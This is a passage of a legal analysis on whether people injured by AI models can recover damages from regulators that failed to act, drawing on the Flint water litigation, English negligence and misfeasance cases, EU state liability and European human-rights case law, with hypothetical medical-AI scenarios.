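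Claimants can get past immunity and still lose under this test. In *Myers v. United States* (1994), families of miners killed in an explosion sued over federal inspectors' failure to find safety violations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the inspectors' work wasn't immune, but the families lost because they didn't satisfy the Good Samaritan rule. Hurricane survivors who sued over formaldehyde in government trailers also overcame immunity at first, then lost because state law would not have made a private person liable.

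### The discretionary function exception

The discretionary function exception keeps the United States immune from claims over official choices that involve policy judgement, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing policy through damages claims.

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. The Court asked two questions:

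1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception doesn't apply.
2. If so, was it the kind of choice that involves public policy?

The Court let the family's claim continue because the agency had to require the data. A federal AI regulator that licensed a model without a legally required safety test would be in much the same position, but no federal body currently licenses frontier models.

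*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second question harder for claimants. Thomas Gaubert was the largest shareholder of a Texas savings and loan association, and blamed its losses on federal regulators who had become involved in running it. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that when the law gives officials discretion, courts must presume that the officials use it for policy reasons. Courts ask whether a decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official was actually thinking. The Court said that careless driving on official business is not, because the choices a driver constantly makes have nothing to do with regulatory policy.

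This protects regulators much more than asking whether they can justify tolerating a breach. A regulator that never considered a breach has no justification for ignoring it, but it may still be immune because a more careful official could have weighed staffing or priorities.

### What the EPA knew about Flint's water

The Flint litigation is the leading modern test of these rules against an inactive regulator. In *Burgess* and a companion lawsuit, which covered almost 5,000 people by 2019, residents accused the EPA of being slow to use its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act and of misleading them about the water. All the Flint cases against the federal government together included more than 9,000 claims for over $8.9 billion, according to Law360's *EPA Forced To Face Flint Residents 4.5B Water Crisis Claims* (2019).

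Michigan had the main responsibility for enforcing the Act, and the EPA was supposed to step in if the state failed. The *Burgess* opinion gives these dates:

| Date | What the EPA learned or did |
| --- | --- |
| April 2014 | Flint switched to river water. Michigan didn't tell the EPA, and didn't have to. |
| February 2015 | Tests at LeeAnn Walters's home had found 104 parts per billion of lead, against a limit of 15. EPA staff told the state that Flint needed corrosion treatment. The state replied, wrongly, that Flint had it. |
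| 24–25 April 2015 | The state admitted that there was no treatment. Miguel Del Toral of the EPA warned that the whole town might have high lead levels. |
| May–June 2015 | The EPA ruled out the plumbing inside Walters's home as the source. Del Toral circulated an internal report on lead in Flint's water. |
| 21 July 2015 | The state disputed the regional office's view that the rules required treatment, and asked EPA headquarters to decide. |
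| 17 August 2015 | The state told Flint to start treatment by 1 January 2016. |
| Late summer 2015 | The EPA learned that the share of Flint's under-fives with elevated blood lead had risen from 2.1% to 4.0%. |
| 16 October 2015 | Flint returned to Detroit's water, and the EPA set up a task force. |
| 3 November 2015 | Headquarters agreed with the regional office. |
| 21 January 2016 | The EPA issued its emergency order. |

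Public warnings had come earlier. General Motors stopped using the city's water at its Flint plant in October 2014 because of concerns about corroded engine parts, according to CNN's *Flint Water Crisis Fast Facts* (2026). But the company's decision doesn't show what the EPA knew at the time.

The dates from April 2015 onward are more damaging. The emergency order came 272 days after the state admitted that there was no treatment, or at least 205 days if counted from June, as the inspector general did. Headquarters took 105 days to answer the state's question about the rules, and Flint had stopped using the river by then.

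The government's best point is that headquarters acknowledged in its answer that the rules could be read in more than one way. An ambiguous safety framework could give an AI regulator a similar excuse for waiting. But Del Toral didn't think the danger depended on the reading of the rules. He wrote to colleagues that they had enough evidence to know there was a problem: "It's just basic chemistry on lead solubility."

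### Why the EPA has not been immune so far

In April 2019 Judge Linda Parker refused to dismiss *Burgess*. She accepted that the EPA could choose how to respond, but held that these weren't policy choices. In her view, Congress had already weighed the rights of states and the cost of federal action when it set the conditions for the EPA to step in, and whether Flint had met those conditions was a scientific question. She also couldn't imagine a policy reason that would justify failing to warn a whole city that its water was poisoning people.

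She also held that the residents had a claim under the Good Samaritan rule. The EPA had taken on the job of overseeing the water system and answering complaints. It had told residents that the state was working with the city to provide water that met health standards, and the residents said they relied on such assurances instead of taking precautions.

Judge Judith Levy reached the same result in parallel lawsuits in August 2020. She found that the EPA hadn't caused the contamination but knew about it and didn't crack down in time, as WKAR (2020) reported.

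After years of gathering evidence, the government made its argument again. Judge Parker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected it separately for each of the EPA's alleged failures (*In re FTCA Flint Water Cases*, 28 January 2025).

The first concerned section 1414 of the Safe Drinking Water Act. If the EPA finds that a water system is breaking the rules, it "shall" notify the state and the supplier. If the state hasn't taken appropriate enforcement action after 30 days, the EPA "shall" order the supplier to comply or sue it. In 2019 Parker thought this left the agency some discretion, but she now adopted Levy's view that it didn't. The EPA may have discretion in deciding whether there is a violation, but the residents were complaining about what it failed to do next. It had no choice about that, so the exception didn't apply.

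Section 1431, the emergency power, is worded more loosely. Under it, the head of the EPA "may take such actions as he may deem necessary". Parker agreed that this gave the agency a choice, but held that its decisions "involved professional and scientific judgments, not multiple and competing policy considerations".

On the misleading assurances, she held that the EPA could decide whether to answer residents' complaints, but had no discretion to give them dangerously inaccurate information when it answered.

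The section 1414 ruling seems stronger than the section 1431 ruling, though it depends on whether the EPA ever "found" a violation. The government says it didn't, but Parker pointed to evidence that the agency had concluded by April 2015 that Flint and the state were breaking the law. At that stage of the case, she had to view disputed evidence in the light most favourable to the residents.

The section 1431 ruling is more vulnerable on appeal. When the federal government should override a state is a classic policy question, whereas the danger of lead is a scientific one. Parker answered that Congress had already settled the policy question, but that is less convincing for a power that Congress left optional. The Sixth Circuit has also protected the EPA in a similar case, where the agency failed to warn people about toxic chemicals on contaminated land. The main difference is that the danger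 in Flint was very obvious and affected nearly 100,000 people.

The government's third attempt to escape liability failed in September 2025, when Parker ruled that the EPA's inaction had increased the risk of lead contamination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loses Third Bid to Escape Liability for Flint Water Crisis* (2025). Mealey's *Judge Declines To Nix Flint Tort Claims* (2025) reports that the lawsuit was by then for $722.4 million, and that claims survived for nine of the 11 bellwether plaintiffs, whose test cases help to guide the rest.

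On 29 December 2025 the court rejected an argument that some residents had claimed too late. It reasoned that they could not have known about the EPA's role until the inspector general described the agency's failings in 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Can't Shake Most Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis* (2025). This could matter a lot for AI, because a regulator might keep incident reports confidential for years. An injured person might know immediately that a model had harmed them but not that a regulator had received a warning.

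The government also relied on an exception for misrepresentation. In January 2026, a judge in the parallel case held that this exception didn't bar the children's claims because they were essentially about negligence, according to *Judge Rebuffs Government’s Bid To Dismiss Flint Lead Contamination Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). Parker had earlier reasoned that the exception mainly concerns financial and commercial losses. An investor who lost money by trusting a regulator's statement about an AI company would therefore have a weaker claim than the children of Flint.

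### The trial and appeal in 2026

These rulings only allow the residents' claims to continue. At trial, the residents still have to prove that the EPA was careless, that acting sooner would have reduced their injuries, and how much compensation they should get.

The first trial in the parallel litigation was for children who had been exposed to the water. It lasted more than a month and ended in March 2026 (Dorsey, *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial*, 2026). In May both sides sent the judge their proposed findings. The government blamed state regulators and city officials, while the plaintiffs blamed the EPA's negligence (Mealey's, *In Posttrial Findings, Parties Dispute Liability For Flint Lead Water Crisis*, 2026).

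Meanwhile, a judge in Detroit had given the government permission to seek an early appeal on both the discretionary function exception and the Good Samaritan rule, according to *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). The Sixth Circuit can refuse to hear the appeal. If it hears the appeal and decides that the exception applies, the courts will have no jurisdiction over the claims it covers, and a victory for the children at trial might also be overturned.

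The Flint water litigation against the EPA was still open in September 2026, when a judge let plaintiffs replace an expert witness who had developed Alzheimer's disease (Dorsey, 2026, *Judge Allows Expert Swap in Flint Water Crisis FTCA Case*). Press coverage up to then reported no judgment against the agency or settlement with it.

Other defendants have paid sooner. Carmody (2025), in *Flint water crisis lawsuits against EPA may finally end up in federal courtrooms*, reported that a settlement fund involving the state, the city and several businesses had started paying and had covered 2,854 property damage claims by Christmas 2025. Michigan's water regulator is part of the state government that settled, so some of this money is arguably compensation for a regulator's failings. But a settlement doesn't establish that other regulators would have to pay.

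Claims over another Michigan disaster failed at trial. In 2020 the privately owned Edenville Dam collapsed and flooded nearby communities, and thousands of people blamed state regulators. AP (2026) reported that a judge cleared the state in April 2026 because he found that extreme rain had caused the collapse and that a lower lake level probably wouldn't have prevented it. Proving causation could be even harder with AI. A claimant might have to show that the regulator would have demanded a particular fix, that the developer would have made it, and that it would have worked.

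### Constitutional claims and state regulators

The US Constitution offers little help against a passive regulator. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a father was abusing his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state hadn't violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the Constitution generally limits what the state does to people and doesn't require it to protect them from each other. The state does have some duty to protect people in its custody, such as prisoners.

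Even when a law says that officials "shall" act, people harmed by their inaction may not be able to claim damages. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), police ignored a mother's calls to enforce a restraining order, and her husband killed their three daughters. Colorado law said that officers "shall" arrest people who violated such orders, but the Supreme Court held that this gave her no constitutional right to enforcement.

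Flint residents did better with a constitutional claim against state and city officials. In *Guertin v. Michigan* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let them argue that officials had violated their bodily integrity by exposing them to contaminated water. Unlike the social workers in *DeShaney*, those officials had helped create the danger. An AI regulator that merely ignored a developer's breach would look more like the social workers.

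Many state bodies can defend ordinary negligence claims with the public duty doctrine, under which a duty that officials owe to everyone, such as enforcing safety laws, isn't owed to any particular person who gets hurt. The doctrine usually doesn't apply if the officials had a special relationship with the victim. In New York, a claimant generally has to show that officials promised to help, knew that inaction could cause harm, had direct contact with the claimant, and led the claimant to rely on them. Someone injured by an AI model whose developer had reported problems to DIGIT would probably fail this test unless DIGIT had promised to help that person.

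California governs damages claims against public bodies mainly by statute. Public bodies aren't liable for injuries caused by failing to enforce a law, which would almost certainly protect the attorney general from a damages claim for not enforcing SB 53. They can be liable for failing to perform a mandatory duty meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, but SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to sue.

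State deadlines can also be short. People with personal injury or property damage claims against Michigan must file a claim or notice within six months. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) describes a case about lead in tap water in which this rule came up.

### A federal AI regulator that ignores an incident report

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI regulator. On 1 March, a developer tells the regulator that its medical model recommended a dangerous dose during a hospital trial in Michigan, and that a nurse caught the error in time. The regulator does nothing. On 1 September, the model makes the same mistake at another Michigan hospital, and a patient named Ruth is seriously injured.

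First, suppose the statute says that the regulator "may" suspend a model that endangers health. Ruth's claim would probably fail. The regulator had a choice, and under *Gaubert* a court would presume that the choice involved policy. The government could argue that the regulator had to consider its limited staff, other dangerous models and the benefits of keeping this one in use.

Ruth could cite Parker's section 1431 ruling and argue that the model's safety was a technical question. But her evidence would be weaker than the Flint residents', because chemists know what corrosive water does to lead pipes, while one dosing error may not show how often a model will repeat it.

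If nobody had opened the report, Ruth could argue that forgetting about it wasn't a policy choice, though courts disagree about this. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the exception wouldn't protect an inspector who was lazy or inattentive. But the Sixth Circuit has said a decision can remain discretionary even if the official negligently failed to consider everything relevant.

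Now suppose the statute says the regulator "shall" review every incident report within 30 days and tell the developer whether to suspend the model. The regulator had no choice but to do this by 31 March, so the exception wouldn't protect its failure. The agency's alleged failure to obtain test data in *Berkovitz* was similar.

Ruth would still have to satisfy the private-person test, because missing a statutory deadline doesn't by itself make a private person liable. Her claim would be fairly strong if the regulator had publicly promised to check every report and the hospital had kept using the model because of that promise, but much weaker if the hospital had never heard of the regulator.

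Ruth would also have to prove that a timely review would have protected her. The regulator could have met its deadline by telling the developer that no suspension was necessary. If a sensible official might have reached that conclusion, she could lose even though the regulator broke the law by missing the deadline.

A third wording, under which the regulator "shall" suspend a model once it finds a danger to health, would look strong but could be easy to avoid. The government could say that the regulator never made such a finding, as it does about Flint. To support damages claims, a statute would need to require both an investigation and a decision by a fixed date.

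### Which federal AI bodies have a duty to enforce

No federal body currently has a statutory duty to punish a developer for an unsafe frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration advises on policy.

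The Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue deceptive AI companies wouldn't support a damages claim either. Under its statute, the decision to bring a case depends partly on whether the Commission thinks it would be in the public interest, and the discretionary function exception protects that sort of judgement.

The Good Samaritan rule might apply to a body without enforcement powers, because it also covers services that people take on voluntarily. If the Center tested a medical model carelessly and told hospitals it was safe, an injured patient could argue that the hospitals had relied on that assurance. The government would respond that deciding how to test the model and what to tell hospitals involved policy. It would find it harder to defend a simple technical mistake, such as reporting the wrong model's results.

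## Claiming damages from a regulator in Britain and Europe

Someone injured by an AI breach that a British regulator tolerated can succeed in negligence against the regulator only if it owed them a duty of care, and English courts rarely find that it did. Such claims are therefore hard to win, even though English law has no general counterpart to the discretionary function exception and Parliament has given only some regulators immunity from damages claims.

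Other routes to damages have different obstacles. Misfeasance in public office doesn't require a duty of care, but the claimant has to prove bad faith. EU law makes public bodies pay damages for serious breaches of rules that give rights to individuals, but few rules on supervision give individuals rights. Human rights law obliges states to protect life, but only against dangers that officials knew or should have known about.

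### English negligence and the duty to protect

Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice in Buckinghamshire and called the police. Three officers came, put up a warning sign, cleared the debris and left at 5.26, taking the sign with them. Between 19 and 26 minutes later, another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing them both. A disciplinary tribunal found all three officers guilty of misconduct, and an inquest jury said they should have stayed until gritters arrived.

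Tindall's widow sued the police for negligence. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously dismissed her claim without a trial. They called the officers' failure "a serious dereliction of their public duty owed to society at large", but held that the officers owed her husband no duty of care.

Under the general rule on omissions, public authorities, like private individuals, usually don't have to protect people from a danger they didn't create. To decide whether an authority made matters worse, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the authority had done nothing. A regulator that opens an inquiry into an AI model, mishandles it and abandons it has usually left the public no worse off than if it had never started. The judges cited an old case in which a river authority owed nothing to the owners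 of flooded land, even though it took 178 days to mend a sea wall that a competent authority would have mended in 14.

A public body doesn't become liable merely because it knew about the danger. The UK Supreme Court's *Poole Borough Council v GN and another* (2019) concerned two children and their mother, whom a council had housed next to a family it allegedly knew to be persistently antisocial. The neighbours threatened and attacked them for years. The council had assigned social workers to the children, but the court held that investigating and monitoring their situation wasn't a service they could be expected to rely on. An AI regulator that collects incident reports and monitors a developer would have a similar but stronger defence, because it would usually have had no contact with the victim.

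Authorities, like anyone else, are liable for injuries they cause themselves. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held the police liable to a 76-year-old woman who was injured when officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer fell on top of her. A regulator might face a similar claim if its own testing crashed a hospital's AI system and harmed a patient.

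One exception to the general rule is that an authority can assume responsibility for someone by promising to protect them. In one case, an ambulance service was liable for the brain damage a woman with asthma suffered when its ambulance came late, after it had repeatedly told her family that one would arrive within minutes. A British regulator that told a patient it had checked a particular AI model might assume responsibility in the same way. A general statement on its website that it "keeps AI safe" almost certainly wouldn't be enough.

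A public body can also become liable by deterring someone who would have helped. Tindall's widow argued that Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the police hadn't arrived. The judges accepted the principle, but she lost because nothing suggested the officers knew, or should have known, that he had been warning anyone.

This exception seems the most useful for AI, because outside researchers often find dangerous flaws and report them privately. Suppose a researcher tells a regulator that she will publish a warning to hospitals on Friday. An official asks her to hold off, saying the regulator is dealing with the flaw, but nobody does. Their emails would prove that the official knew about her plan. An injured patient would still have to show that the hospital would have acted on her warning.

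Control over the danger can also create a duty. The Home Office, for example, had a duty to stop young offenders in its custody from damaging a yacht. But Tindall's lawyers conceded, and the judges agreed, that an unused power of control doesn't create a duty. This is a serious problem for claims about tolerated breaches, which are mostly about powers an overseer didn't use.

Some academics have argued that the police should owe a duty simply because they are protectors. The UK Supreme Court said this couldn't be reconciled with *Michael* (2015), which concerned a woman whose former partner murdered her after the police gave her emergency call too low a priority. The judges in *Michael* thought taxpayers shouldn't have to compensate victims for what a third party did. Applying that argument to AI is reasonable when the developer can pay, but much harder on the victim when it can't.

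A claimant can instead sue for breach of the statute itself, but only if Parliament meant the statute to support private claims. The claimants in *Poole* accepted that the statute in their case did not.

### Misfeasance in public office

A claim for misfeasance does not require a duty of care, but it does require much worse conduct than negligence. Litigation Letter's *Misfeasance in Public Office* summarises the two forms of the tort, as the House of Lords defined them in May 2000. In one, an official sets out to injure someone. In the other, the official knows that an act is beyond their powers and that it will probably injure the claimant.

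The Law Gazette's *Tort* notes that the second form requires only that the official was recklessly indifferent to both the illegality and the injury. The official must have actually suspected both and not cared. A failure to act can also count, but only if the law required action and the official decided not to act, rather than, for example, forgetting about a file.

An official might know that the law requires her to suspend a dangerous AI model, and expect patients to come to harm, but leave it running because her minister likes the company. If a patient is then injured, that would be misfeasance. She would not be liable for misfeasance if she wrongly believed that she had no power to suspend the model, however careless she was, or if the law gave her a choice and she honestly made a bad one.

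The leading case, *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England (No. 3)* (2001), shows how hard this is to prove. The Bank of England, then the banking regulator, licensed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1980 and closed it in July 1991, after its senior staff had committed vast fraud. More than 6,000 depositors sued for about £550 million, according to the House of Lords judgment. They alleged that officials had deliberately ignored what was going on. They couldn't sue for negligence because the Banking Act 1987 protected the regulator unless it had acted in bad faith.

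The depositors had some good evidence about what the Bank of England knew. For years the Bank relied on supervisors in Luxembourg, although its own officials kept pointing out that BCCI's real base was London. In January 1990 it let BCCI stay open after two of the group's companies had agreed to plead guilty to money laundering in Florida. In *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), Lord Steyn wrote that from April 1990 the Bank indisputably knew that BCCI was in imminent danger of collapse, and that depositors would lose money unless someone rescued it. He was in the three-to-two majority in the House of Lords that let the case go to trial.

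The trial began in January 2004. The two sides' opening speeches took 205 days in total, and BCCI's liquidators, who were running the case, called no witnesses. They dropped the case without warning on 2 November 2005. The judge cleared the Bank and all 22 of the accused staff, and wrote that he had told the Lord Chief Justice the case was "a farce". These details come from a press release by the Bank of England (2006), which had an interest in publicising them but was quoting a published judgment.

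The claim also cost about £113 million, most of which would otherwise have gone to BCCI's creditors. The Bank kept £73.6 million in costs and £1.7 million in interest, according to the Bank of England's *BCCI Costs* (2006). Dawn's *BCCI lawsuit against BoE collapses* reported that the liquidators had spent about £38 million of their own.

In the newspaper column *Jeremy Warner's Outlook*, Warner wrote that the case should never have gone ahead, but that the Bank could reasonably be accused of at least negligence. If he was right, the law forced the depositors to allege more than their evidence suggested. The evidence pointed to officials who had been slow and too trusting, but the depositors had to accuse them of dishonesty because the immunity blocked any lesser claim. Anyone considering a similar claim against an AI regulator should already have an internal message showing what an official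 believed, and shouldn't count on finding one after the claim begins.

### London Capital and Finance and the immunity of the financial regulator

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has much the same protection today. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA isn't liable in damages for anything it does or fails to do in carrying out its functions, unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights. This already matters for AI, because the FCA supervises banks, insurers and investment firms that use it.

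London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold risky "mini-bonds", which were loans from members of the public to the company. About 11,600 people had invested some £237 million by the time it collapsed in January 2019. Selling these bonds wasn't a regulated activity, but the FCA had authorised LCF for other business in 2016, and the company advertised this authorisation to look safe.

In December 2020, a government-commissioned investigation by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, found that the FCA had not supervised LCF effectively. A financial adviser had written to the FCA with detailed concerns in November 2015, and other people had rung its call centre. Some call handlers dismissed suspicions of fraud because the bonds were unregulated, and a few wrongly reassured callers that their money was protected. Staff dealt with LCF's repeated breaches of the advertising rules one at a time,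 without considering what they meant together. The FCA made LCF withdraw its marketing in December 2018, three years after the adviser's letter.

Regulators could miss many AI breaches in the same way. A developer might have a licence for one product and use it to promote another, while complaints about the second product go to staff who are instructed to check only the first.

Gloster found failures of organisation and training, which did not amount to bad faith, so the investors had no realistic claim for damages against the FCA. Britain's deposit and investment protection fund had paid £57.6 million to about 2,900 of them, mostly people to whom LCF had given misleading advice. In April 2021 the government announced a scheme to pay the rest 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each, minus any interest they had already received. It expected to pay about £120 million to some 8,800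 people, and Parliament passed an Act to authorise the scheme.

LCF investors got most of their money back much faster than the BCCI depositors could have through the courts, and without having to prove anything about an official's state of mind. But they had no right to compensation, and ministers called LCF's circumstances exceptional and stressed that the state doesn't normally pay for failed investments. There was no such scheme for people who lost money in Blackmore Bond, another mini-bond company that the FCA had been warned about.

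The FCA also has a complaints scheme, with an independent commissioner who can recommend compensation. The FCA can refuse to pay.

### When EU countries have to pay

Claimants in the EU can sue a member state for breaching EU law. The Court of Justice established this in *Francovich* (1991), brought by Italian workers whose insolvent employers owed them wages. Italy had failed to set up the guarantee fund that an EU directive required. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), about a French brewer that German beer rules had shut out of the market, the Court set three conditions:

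1. The rule that the state broke was intended to give rights to individuals.
2. The breach was sufficiently serious.
3. The breach directly caused the claimant's loss.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the state "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits on its discretion. Courts look at how clear the rule was, how much choice it left the state, and whether the breach was deliberate or excusable. If the state had little or no choice, breaking the rule may be enough. The claimant doesn't have to prove bad faith, so this test is much easier to meet than the one for misfeasance.

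The first condition usually protects regulators. Peter Paul and two other Germans lost savings when their bank failed in 1997. They said the German supervisor had neglected its job, and argued that several EU banking directives entitled them to proper supervision. In *Peter Paul* (2004), the Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the directives required supervision but gave depositors no right to have supervisors act in their interest. The Court also accepted a German law under which the supervisor acted only in the public interest. It noted that banking supervision is complex and has to protect many interests, including the stability of the financial system.

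The House of Lords had already reached a similar conclusion in the BCCI case, *Three Rivers District Council et al. v. Bank of England* (2000). It held that the 1977 banking directive wasn't intended to confer rights on individual depositors, according to the headnote.

A 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice is a bad sign for people seeking damages under the AI Act. A resident of the Paris area had claimed €21 million from France, alleging that illegal air pollution had made him ill. The court held that the EU's air quality limits were clear and protected public health, but gave individuals no right to compensation. The AI Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas banking directives were largely about letting banks operate across borders. That difference may not be enough to help AI claimants, because a safety rule for everyone resembles a pollution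 limit.

*Kantarev* (2018), a case about a Bulgarian bank, is more encouraging for claimants. EU law required the authorities to decide within five working days whether customers had lost access to their deposits, because that decision triggered payouts. The Court held that this rule gave depositors rights and that a customer could claim damages for the delay. The duty was precise, had a deadline, and benefited people whom the authorities could identify.

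Very little of the AI Act works like that. Article 86 lets people affected by certain AI decisions demand an explanation, but from whoever used the system, not the regulator. Article 79 comes closer. It requires national authorities to evaluate an AI system when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk, and to order corrections if they find that it breaks the rules. This helps with the second condition, because the authority has little choice once it has made a finding. A court could still say that the duty exists to protect the public in general, and that seems the more likely outcome after the air pollution case. The provisions on fines are even weaker for claimants, because the money goes to the public purse and not to the victim.

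National law can be more generous to claimants. In 2016 France's highest administrative court held the state liable because its medicines agency had left Mediator, a diabetes drug often prescribed for weight loss, on the market after July 1999. By then the agency had enough evidence of the danger. Patients didn't have to prove gross fault. A regulator that left a dangerous medical AI model in use might well be liable in France on the same reasoning.

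Germany is much stricter with claims against financial supervisors. The German supervisor responded to press reports of fraud at the payments company Wirecard by banning bets against the company's shares. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Investors' claims against the supervisor failed because it acts only in the public interest.

British claimants can no longer use *Francovich* for things that happened after Brexit.

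### Suing the EU over the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so no member state is liable for its failings. A claimant would sue the EU in the General Court under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, normally within five years. The conditions are essentially those of *Brasserie du Pêcheur*. The claimant must show an actual loss, but doesn't have to meet the requirement of individual concern, which blocks most actions for failure to act.

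EU institutions are liable for failing to act only if EU law required them to act, so the Commission's optional power to fine is a poor basis for a claim. The AI Office's duty to adopt a decision after finding certain breaches is a better basis. A victim could rely on that duty if the Office found such a breach and then adopted no decision, but would still have to argue that the duty was meant to protect individuals.

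In 2017 the Court of Justice awarded €7,000 to a woman who had sued over the European Ombudsman's handling of her complaint about a recruitment competition. The court found serious lapses in the Ombudsman's duty to investigate diligently. A person or company could try the same argument if the AI Office formally took up their complaint and then mishandled it. However, the award was for the woman's loss of trust in the institution, and a similar sum would fall far short of covering a serious injury.

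Even claims over deaths have failed on causation. Relatives of French people who died of the human form of mad cow disease sued the Council and the Commission for acting too late and doing too little. The court dismissed their claim in 2006 because they hadn't shown that the institutions' conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the deaths. Decisions by national governments and farmers had also affected the outcome. In an AI case, the Office would likewise argue that others contributed to the harm, including the developer, the hospital or company that used the model, and the national authority.

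### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect people's lives, including from dangers created by private companies and criminals. It binds Britain and every EU country. The EU itself hasn't joined the Convention, so nobody can take its AI Office to the European Court of Human Rights.

In May 1991, court-appointed experts warned that a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul had no system to prevent methane explosions, endangering the people in the slum below it. The city council tried to have the report set aside. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and 39 people died as waste buried their homes. Maşallah Öneryıldız lost nine relatives. A Turkish court convicted two mayors of negligence and fined each the equivalent of less than €10.

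In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Article 2, the right to life, because the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to people living near a rubbish tip but didn't reduce the risk or tell the residents about it. The court also condemned the token punishment. It awarded Öneryıldız €45,250 and each of his three adult sons €33,750. The tip was a public facility, but the court said the duty applies to "any activity, whether public or not", that may put lives at risk, and especially to dangerous industries.

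*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) is more relevant to a regulator that tolerates breaches by others. Private businesses and organised crime had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste around Naples and Caserta, an area of about 2.9 million people, since at least 1988. Parliamentary inquiries reported on it in the 1990s. In 1997 a former crime boss told one of them, in testimony kept secret until 2013, that the waste would kill people. The government did not pass a decree setting out a more coordinated response until December 2013.

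Italy argued that the residents hadn't proved that the waste caused their own or their relatives' illnesses. The Strasbourg court replied that scientific uncertainty about individual cases didn't remove the duty to protect people from a serious and well-documented danger. It found a violation because Italy had responded slowly and haphazardly. The court postponed its decision on compensation and gave Italy two years to carry out a comprehensive clean-up strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

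The residents won an order that dealt with the danger itself, which none of the other damages routes offers. But the order came more than 25 years after officials learned what was happening.

### A real and immediate risk from AI

The usual test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded him and killed his father. The state is responsible if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and failed to take steps within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The family's claim failed this test because the police did not have enough evidence that the teacher would kill.

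The risk can be below 50%. In *Rabone* (2012), a British hospital let a suicidal patient go home, and she killed herself. An expert put the risk at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% on the third. The Supreme Court considered that risk real and took "immediate" to mean present and continuing. Her parents received £5,000 each.

An AI model that has already made the same dangerous error in several hospitals could meet this test. The regulator would have a record of the error and who is exposed to it, much as Istanbul's authorities had the experts' report.

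Catastrophic but unprecedented risks are different because the risk to each person can be tiny. To use invented figures, suppose a developer releases a frontier model without a required test, creating a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people in Britain. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which would alarm a sensible regulator. But for each of Britain's 68 million people, the added risk of dying is about 1 in 680,000, roughly 1/34,000 of the lowest risk in *Rabone*.

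Claimants don't always have to show that they personally faced a high risk. In the Istanbul case, it was enough that the people living near the tip were endangered as a group. With AI, though, the group is the whole population, and nobody knows whether the danger is real. Heatwaves are a known threat to older people, yet in a 2024 climate case against Switzerland the Strasbourg court refused to recognise four elderly women as individual victims because they hadn't shown that their own exposure was intense enough.

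*Cannavacciuolo* helps claimants somewhat, since it allows for scientific uncertainty. But Italy knew that the waste was toxic and where much of it was, and the uncertainty was about its effects on particular residents. When a developer skips a test, officials may not know whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. A claim would be much stronger if someone had done the test and found the ability. For example, if Britain's AI Security Institute warned ministers that a released model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the ministers couldn't easily deny knowing of a serious danger.

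Britain could still lose a case at the European Court of Human Rights even though the institute has no power to stop the model. Article 2 also requires states to have laws that regulate dangerous activities, so the lack of an AI statute could itself be a breach. British courts couldn't award damages for it, because failing to propose legislation isn't unlawful under the Human Rights Act 1998. Claims under that Act against an existing regulator normally have to start within a year.

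### The five claims on one set of facts

Suppose that in March 2029 a regulator learns that a developer skipped a legally required test of a model that sets drug doses in hospitals. The model has twice recommended a fatal dose, and nurses caught the error each time. Officials agree that the developer broke the law and that the regulator could suspend the model, but they do nothing. In September the model makes the same error, and a patient called Daniel dies. His widow, Marta, wants compensation.

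The regulator in the English claims is Britain's medicines and medical devices agency. For state liability, it is a national authority in an EU country. For the claim against the EU, it is the AI Office, and the skipped test concerned the underlying general-purpose model.

Marta's best claim against an overseer is probably the human rights claim, because the two earlier errors were specific warnings about a model still in use. But it would pay much less than a successful claim against the developer, which she should pursue first if the developer has money.

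| Route | Duty | Fault | Causation | Immunity | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English negligence | Probably none, unless the agency made Daniel a promise or put off someone who would have warned the hospital | Carelessness, which is easy to show here | A suspension would probably have saved him | No general immunity; a future AI statute could create one | Full compensation, but the claim would probably fail for lack of a duty |
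| Misfeasance in public office | No duty of care needed, but the officials' inaction must have been unlawful | They knew, or didn't care, that it was unlawful and that patients would probably suffer | Their decision caused his death | FCA-style immunity doesn't cover bad faith | Full compensation, but very unlikely without damning internal messages |
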